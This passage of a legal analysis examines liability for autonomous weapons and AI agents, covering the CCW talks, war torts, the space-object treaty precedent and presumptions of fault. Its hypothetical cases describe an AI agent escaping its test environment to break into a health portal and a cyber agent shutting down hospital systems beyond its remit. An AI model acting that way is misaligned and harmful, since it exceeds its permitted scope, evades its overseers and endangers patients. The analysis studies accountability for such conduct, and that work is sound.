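The December text recommends understandable interfaces, clear instructions and training to promote accountability and reduce "the risk of unintended engagements". Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, objects to the term "unintended engagements". IHL has no such category, and Kgomosotho argues that most unintended engagements are indiscriminate attacks, which the law prohibits outright. A promise to minimise them would treat a prohibited act as a technical fault and direct attention to what the attacker intended, when the law should be concerned with the effects.

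The US Defense Department's definition gives this criticism some support. As Kgomosotho quotes it, the term covers force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, "including unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war allows. An attack that a commander expects to cause excessive civilian harm is already unlawful, and putting that harm in the same category as a software error makes it sound like an accident.

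But the claim that nearly all such engagements are indiscriminate goes too far. In case A, the army directs its munition at a specific military objective, and an error rate of one in 100 does not obviously make the attack indiscriminate. Gaeta and Pacholska disagree about mistaken attacks, which suggests that the existing terms do not settle the matter. Engineers and trainers also need a word for errors they should prevent, whether or not a court would find those errors unlawful.

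The phrase becomes harmful if a government uses it as a defence. By saying "the engagement was unintended", a government may answer an accusation that its army aimed at civilians, but not an accusation that the army used a system whose effects it could not anticipate. The same text can therefore include both expressions, as long as nobody treats the softer one as a replacement for the ban.

### What the governments want

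The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepts the elements as a basis for negotiation but proposes two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC argues that such weapons would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that police forces and armed groups might also acquire them. It made the case again after the November conference in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). An investigator could establish a breach of this ban largely from the target profile, without asking whom the user intended to kill.

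The other addition would limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The December text had a similar restriction, but later drafts omitted it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. A system that recognises the bus correctly could still attack it unlawfully, because the bus is no longer a military target. The restriction would prevent that error but not the one in case A, where the munition is already limited to radars and misidentifies the bus as one.

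Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it said that IHL already applies fully to weapons with AI and that states should choose their own methods of human control. Russia added that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages. Turkey says the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

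The United States prefers voluntary norms, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. In the September session it also proposed wording that tied the rules to law applicable in armed conflict, and the chair later summarised the adopted elements in similar terms. Bangladesh had wanted a broader reference to international law that would include the rules on the use of force, state responsibility and international crimes. The narrower wording leaves those rules in force but gives a claimant less help in connecting them with autonomous weapons.

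Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate based on the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also says the final report does not reflect all the progress made, but considers it a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

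### The November 2026 decision

Supporters of a treaty then needed a mandate from the CCW's Review Conference in November. The seven states asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

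The conference agreed to less than either proposal. On 21 November it gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but it did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. According to JURIST, the group is to make a recommendation, and states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

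The campaign coalition had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse. Switzerland, which presided, called it a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

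The decision changes nothing yet for a strike like the one in case A. A claimant can cite the September elements as evidence of what states consider careful practice, but has to find the binding duty in Additional Protocol I, customary law or another existing source. If the group does produce a protocol, it will bind only the states that accept it, which may not include some of the main producers of these weapons.

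### What the texts leave out

The elements concern weapons in armed conflict, so they do not cover case C, in which an AI agent enters a health portal in peacetime. The agent is not a weapon that the CCW regulates, and no armed forces are using it.

It is less clear whether the elements cover Case B. If the state released its cyber agent in peacetime, they do not apply. During an armed conflict, the hospital's government could argue that an agent able to shut down life-support equipment is "capable" of engaging a target with loss of life as a result. It would still have to show that the agent is a weapon or part of one. The group's examples and safeguards suggest that its members were thinking mainly of physical weapons. One safeguard, a geographical perimeter, is difficult to apply to software that moves between rented servers in several countries.

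Systems that recommend targets for a human to approve are also mostly outside the definition, because a person intervenes before the attack. The definition therefore probably excludes the strike on the school in Minab. Sari's point about networked components might extend it to some supporting software, but only when that software works with a weapon that can choose and engage a target without an operator.

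The December text's largest omission for anyone trying to assign intent is individual criminal liability. It does not define a crime, lower the threshold in Article 30 of the Rome Statute to recklessness or negligence, or deal separately with programmers and manufacturers. IHLYI, a non-governmental group that spoke in September, asked states to remember the individuals behind the label "private sector", including those who design, program and test these systems. Even if every element of the text became binding, a state could be responsible for skipping a legal review while the official who decided to skip it had committed no international crime.

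## Proposed rules that do not depend on intent to harm

The elements that states adopted in Geneva do not create a crime or give victims a right to compensation, so they would do little for the families of the people on the bus in case A. Scholars have proposed several rules that would let those families, or a prosecutor, win without proving that anyone meant to harm civilians.

| Proposal | Who is liable | What the other side must prove | What follows |
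|---|---|---|---|
| An offence of deploying an uncontrollable system | The official or commander who approved it | That nobody could control the system in that setting, and that the accused knew this | Punishment, even if the system harms no one |
| Recklessness for war crimes | The commander or operator | That the accused knew of a serious, unjustified risk to civilians and took it | Punishment |
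| War torts | The state | That a system the state fielded seriously violated IHL and caused damage | Reparation, usually money |
| Objective standards | The people and companies that design, deploy or host the system | That they took less than reasonable care or, for some activities, only that harm resulted | Damages |
| A presumption of fault | Whoever deployed the system | That harm occurred and the deployer has not produced adequate records | Liability, unless the deployer disproves fault |

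### Punishing the decision to deploy

A prosecutor who cannot find a guilty mind at the time of the strike may find one earlier, when someone bought the system or approved its use. McDougall discusses three such proposals. Geoffrey Corn would hold procurement officials responsible if the weapon's failures were objectively foreseeable when they reviewed it. Neha Jain (not the Jain who wrote on cyber capabilities) would hold the commander who authorises the system for a particular operation guilty if the commander overlooked a substantial and unjustifiable risk and doing so was a gross departure from reasonable care. Hin-Yan Liu would punish anyone who introduces such systems into battle, much as the law punishes people who recruit child soldiers regardless of what the children go on to do.

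None of these versions requires knowledge. Corn and Neha Jain propose forms of negligence, and McDougall reads Liu's offence as one of strict liability. A narrower offence could still require a guilty mind by applying only if the accused knew that nobody could control the weapon in the place where they sent it. A test report could prove that knowledge, and prosecutors would not have to show that the accused knew anything about the victim.

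In case A, a court would probably acquit the commander of this narrower offence, because a munition with a known and stable error rate is not out of control. If an officer loaded new, untested recognition software and launched the munition over a city, the crime would be complete at launch. In case B, an official who released the cyber agent after seeing it shut down relays it should have left alone in trials could be guilty if the offence also applied in peacetime. Case C would need an offence in national law that covers managers who restart a test knowing that its agents can escape.

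McDougall objects that the offences proposed by Corn and Neha Jain do not cover the hardest case, in which officials make every proper check and the system still kills civilians unpredictably. That is true, but it is hard to say what a court would be punishing those officials for. Liu's proposed offence covers this case, but as McDougall points out, it would in effect ban autonomous weapons.

A more practical difficulty is that states usually prohibit conduct before they make it an international crime. When members of the ICC consider a new crime, they check whether the conduct is already prohibited. In 2017 they added the use of biological weapons, blinding lasers, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. A proposal on anti-personnel mines had not succeeded when McDougall wrote in 2019. The Rome Statute's provision on inherently indiscriminate weapons applies only to those that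 are comprehensively banned and listed in an annex, which states have never adopted.

No treaty currently makes it an offence to deploy an uncontrollable AI system. The draft ban from Geneva on systems whose effects nobody can anticipate could provide that prohibition if it became binding.

### Recklessness as enough for a war crime

Another way to hold the commander criminally liable is to lower the mental element of war crimes to recklessness. The ICC's judges could do this by interpreting Article 30 more broadly, but since the Bemba decision they have read it to require near-certainty. Seven-eighths of the member states would have to ratify an amendment to that article.

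It would be easier to add a new war crime with its own mental element, which Article 30 permits. The Statute already sets a lower mental threshold for the crime of recruiting children or using them to fight. The new crime would bind only the states that accepted it.

In case A, a prosecutor could then charge a commander who had read the test report and had no good reason to take the risk. A commander who never saw the report would have a good defence. Case B would qualify only if it happened in an armed conflict and someone had knowingly risked harm to civilians, and case C would not qualify.

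The usual objection is that criminal guilt loses its meaning without a guilty mind. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) raises this objection to proposals based on negligence. The law of war accepts some unintended civilian deaths if they are not excessive. If carelessness were a war crime, nearly every commander would be a war criminal, and prosecutors would appear to choose defendants for political reasons. It would also be hard to explain why a careless user of an autonomous weapon should go to prison when a careless user of ordinary artillery does not.

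Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's line that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". Negligence law weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, which suits useful but dangerous activities. It suits war crimes poorly, because no level of them is acceptable, however burdensome they are to prevent.

This seems right about negligence but much weaker against recklessness, because someone who sees a risk to civilians and takes it without good reason does have a guilty mind. Crootof treats recklessness as sufficient under existing law, and thinks a court could convict a person who recklessly used a system that could not tell lawful from unlawful targets in a city. That view fits the word "wilfully" in the older treaties better than it fits the ICC's case law.

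The 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz suggests that few people might be liable under a recklessness standard. Drake recounts in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the gunship took off early, without its list of protected buildings, and that its video feed failed. Senior officers confirmed the crew's coordinates without checking their own copy of the list. Twelve minutes into the attack, the airbase learned that the target was a hospital, but another 17 minutes passed before anyone realised the mistake.

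Most of these people seem careless, and perhaps only someone who understood the warning and let the attack continue would have been reckless. Drake argues that a lower mental threshold would not solve the problem, and McDougall doubts that using a well-tested autonomous weapon would count as reckless.

Criminal liability for recklessness or negligence has more support in case law and legislation than the other criminal proposal. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state in the Galić case. In 1921, a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill all enemy wounded. According to Crootof, Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. These examples don't bind the ICC, but they show that a legal system can punish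 careless killing in war without treating every commander as a criminal.

### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer normally pays compensation. Crootof proposes the term "war tort" for a serious violation of international humanitarian law that makes a state responsible, whether or not anyone committed a war crime. The same strike can be both a war tort and a war crime, just as an assault can lead to a criminal trial and a civil claim.

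Crootof proposes strict state liability for autonomous weapons. Victims would not have to prove that a designer, programmer or commander had been careless, which Crootof thinks would be nearly impossible. The state could reduce its liability by proving that the victim had knowingly assumed an unreasonable risk. It would still be liable if someone hacked the weapon, which would give it a reason to improve security.

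Strict liability has another advantage over negligence. Under a negligence rule, an army that takes reasonable care owes nothing, however often it uses the weapon. Under strict liability it pays for every violation, so it also has a reason to consider whether each launch is worthwhile. In case A, the army would have to consider the number of launches (300) as well as the 1 per cent error rate.

Crootof proposes putting the rule in a treaty and, ideally, creating a special tribunal. Independent officials could bring claims for victims who cannot afford to sue or whose governments prefer to stay silent. States might accept such a tribunal more readily than the International Court of Justice because it could hear only one kind of claim.

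Although the 2016 proposal is for "strict" liability, victims would still have to prove a serious violation of IHL. Pacholska finds it defensible to say that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the rule against attacking civilians. If that is right, the families in case A might recover nothing. They could still win on Gaeta's view, or if the army had skipped a feasible precaution. In a later article with the same title, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) removes the need to prove a violation by proposing that states also pay for lawful acts of war that harm civilians. The families in case A would then need to prove only that the army's munition destroyed the bus.

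Both versions concern armed conflict. They would help the hospital in case B only if the outage was part of such a conflict, and they would not apply to the company's agent in case C.

Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility, which suggests that war torts would add little to the law. In a sense that is correct, because a state already owes full reparation for a violation, but victims lack a place to claim it and a government willing to pay.

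States may be unwilling to accept open-ended liability. Crootof admits that they have resisted it for decades in environmental law, but expects them to prefer paying to being called criminals. The United States offered to compensate the victims' families soon after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner. It settled with Iran for 61.8 million dollars but never admitted fault. Crootof also predicts that without a civil remedy, public anger will push courts to stretch criminal law, though courts have not yet done so.

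Payment could also become a licence to harm, since Coffee's remark that tort law "prices" conduct applies to war torts too. The airliner settlement came to about 213,000 dollars for each of the 290 dead, so the price might be low. Suppose that one misidentification in five destroys a bus and kills 30 people. At the settlement's rate, each such strike would cost the army about 6.4 million dollars. But with a 1% chance of misidentification per launch, the expected cost of a launch would be only 0.01 × 0.2 × 6.4 million, or about 13,000 dollars, which would hardly persuade an army to give up a useful weapon.

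Part of the reply is that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, so a commander who treated compensation as the price of deliberately killing civilians could still go to prison. Many victims also receive nothing now, so even a small payment would be an improvement for them. Judging by the figures, though, compensation alone probably would not make armies much more careful. Drake considers war torts flawed too, and would instead weigh a weapon's military value against the chance of holding someone responsible. If nobody can determine that balance, Drake would ban further work on the weapons until someone can.

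No state has adopted a war torts regime. The nearest practice is voluntary payment. Between 2001 and spring 2007, the United States paid about 32 million dollars to civilians injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those killed. The NATO agreement on troops stationed abroad lets people in the host country claim damages for torts by foreign forces.

### The precedent of falling satellites

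States have accepted liability without fault for one dangerous technology, space objects. The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. For damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault.

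The split makes sense because people on the ground did not choose to take part in space flight, while states with satellites accept some of its risks. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this split by making states absolutely liable for harm to civilians and neutral countries, but liable for damage to enemy forces only if they were at fault.

Several other terms limit what a launching state has to pay:

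- It owes less, or nothing, if it proves that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. It loses this defence if its own activity broke international law.
- Its own nationals cannot claim under the treaty, nor can foreigners who were taking part in the operation.
- A claimant normally has one year to present a claim.
- If negotiations fail for a year, either side can demand a three-member claims commission, but the award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

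McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* reports only one known claim by one state against another for damage from a space object. The claim followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, which broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978. The Canadian government's *COSMOS 954* estimates that radioactive debris fell across 124,000 square kilometres.

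Canada spent about 13.97 million Canadian dollars finding and removing the debris, and claimed 6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that the claim covered only the extra costs, not what Canada would have paid for staff and equipment anyway. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million "in full and final settlement", without expressly acknowledging liability. That was just under half of the claim and about a fifth of what Canada had spent.

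Canada's statement of claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reprints in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), relied on the treaty's absolute liability, so Canada did not have to establish why the satellite failed or what any Soviet engineer had known. Because the debris had destroyed no buildings, Canada had to argue that making land unfit for use was damage to property. The hospital in case B could similarly argue that unusable servers are damaged property, even if a technician could eventually restart them.

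Canada also claimed that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for activities with a high degree of risk. If accepted, this principle might already cover autonomous weapons. But a settlement with no admission of liability is poor evidence for it, and states that wanted the rule for satellites wrote a treaty. Canada further argued that the satellite's mere entry violated its sovereignty, which Schwartz and Berlin consider "extremely weak" as a basis for damages. Australia might get a similar response if it sought damages because an agent had entered a portal and changed nothing.

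The treaty's definition of a launching state would have the greatest effect in case C. It includes any state "from whose territory or facility a space object is launched", so a government can owe compensation for a private company's rocket. A similar treaty for AI agents would make the company's home state pay for the break-in, whether or not the state had exercised due diligence. The AI treaty would need a broader definition of damage, because the space treaty covers only death, injury and harm to property, and copying a file causes none of these.

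States have accepted open-ended liability for damage caused by satellites, which partly answers the claim that they never would. But they made awards non-binding by default, and the only known claim, over Cosmos 954, cost the Soviet Union a modest sum. Satellites also rarely cause such damage, whereas an army that fires hundreds of munitions could expect claims every month, and its government would know this before signing a similar treaty.

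Removing the need to prove fault also does not show who caused the harm. Canada knew whose satellite had fallen, and one fragment even had Cyrillic lettering on it. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) notes that a state whose satellite is hit in orbit may be unable to trace one piece of debris among millions. The hospital's government in case B is closer to that position, because even under absolute liability it would first have to find out whose agent shut down the servers.

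### Objective standards for the people behind the system

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the premise that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people and companies behind the program to objective standards, which compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant thought. In their view, replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care.

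Under this approach, someone who uses an AI program may be liable for what it does on their behalf, as an employer can be for what an employee does. A developer may be liable for a defective design if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a safer alternative. A company that hosts a program for others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

Case C fits this approach best. The health service could argue that a reasonable company would have isolated its test agent from the internet, without having to find an employee who intended the break-in. In case B, the same reasoning would count against officials who let the agent run destructive commands abroad without approval. In case A, the families could argue that the munition was defective if a cheap camera check would have prevented most misidentifications.

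Ayres and Balkin wrote about American law, with defamation and copyright as their examples. A claimant abroad would face further obstacles, because no international court hears ordinary damages claims against companies and national courts usually grant foreign states immunity. The health service in case C could sue the developer in a national court, but the hospital in case B might be unable to sue the defendant state there.

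Their reasoning also supports civil liability better than punishment. They explain that the law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a person accused of making online threats understood that the messages were threatening, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. An AI program has no liberty to protect, but a commander on trial does, so the argument is not a good reason to imprison someone on an objective standard.

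Another objection is that there may be no suitable human to hold liable. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in the responsible position. Arbel and colleagues add that penalties on owners will not prevent all the harm, because the purpose of delegating to agents is to let them make countless decisions without human review.

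Ayres and Balkin have a partial reply, because they think the law should also regulate the decision to use AI at all. An owner who cannot supervise an agent can decide not to release it. But when nobody can find the owner, the law may need a registration rule before any standard of care is useful.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes letting courts use a list of factors to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. This could preserve rules that mention intent. For war crimes, though, the court would still need a human defendant with the required state of mind.

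Domestic law has already adopted parts of the objective approach. Negligence and product liability do not depend on intent, and a Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin cite lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew about it. In international law, the closest equivalents are due diligence and the duty to take precautions in attack, both of which measure conduct against what was reasonable or feasible.

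### Presuming fault when records are missing

The deployer of an AI system usually has the evidence about it. A court could therefore presume fault unless the deployer produces adequate records, such as test results, instructions, permissions and logs.

The law already shifts burdens in this way. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, courts can presume negligence from the injury itself when there is no evidence of how the defendant behaved. The space treaty makes the launching state prove its defence. A US Senate bill of December 2023, which Ayres and Balkin cite, was more closely related to AI. It would have removed the need to prove intent for certain violations of securities law, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

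In case A, the munition destroys itself on impact, so requiring the army to produce its internal logs would be unfair. The army could still produce the test report, the mission order and any data the munition transmitted before the strike. If it produced none of these, a tribunal could presume that it had failed to take feasible precautions. In case B, the cyber command would have to explain what it had told and permitted the agent to do. In case C, the company could use its transcripts to show what happened, but if it had deleted them, it would have to prove in some other way that it had taken care.

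Chiappetta and Mahari recommend structured logging for AI systems with stable goals and limited planning ability, and stronger controls for more autonomous ones. A presumption would give deployers a financial reason to follow this advice, because they would rely on the records in their defence.

Presumptions may also hold blameless parties responsible, since an enemy can destroy a command post and its files, and a small company may lose data through an ordinary fault. This objection is decisive for criminal trials, because Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof. It is less serious for states and companies, which would pay money and could use other evidence to rebut the presumption. A state with secrets to protect could also choose to pay and keep its records closed, an option that could not be offered in a criminal trial.

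No international court has adopted such a presumption for AI systems, and even in *Corfu Channel* the burden of proof stayed with Britain.

Ayres and Balkin also suggest presuming that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. For genocide, this presumption would replace the special intent that defines the crime with foresight. A missing log is not evidence of special intent either, so a court that presumed intent from one would convict people of genocide for what may have been recklessness or poor record-keeping.

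The presumption is also unnecessary there. The judgment on Srebrenica established that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent a genocide without sharing the killers' purpose. If an army cannot produce records of how it checked its targets, a tribunal could presume that the army failed to take precautions, and could order compensation without deciding whether anyone intended to destroy the group.
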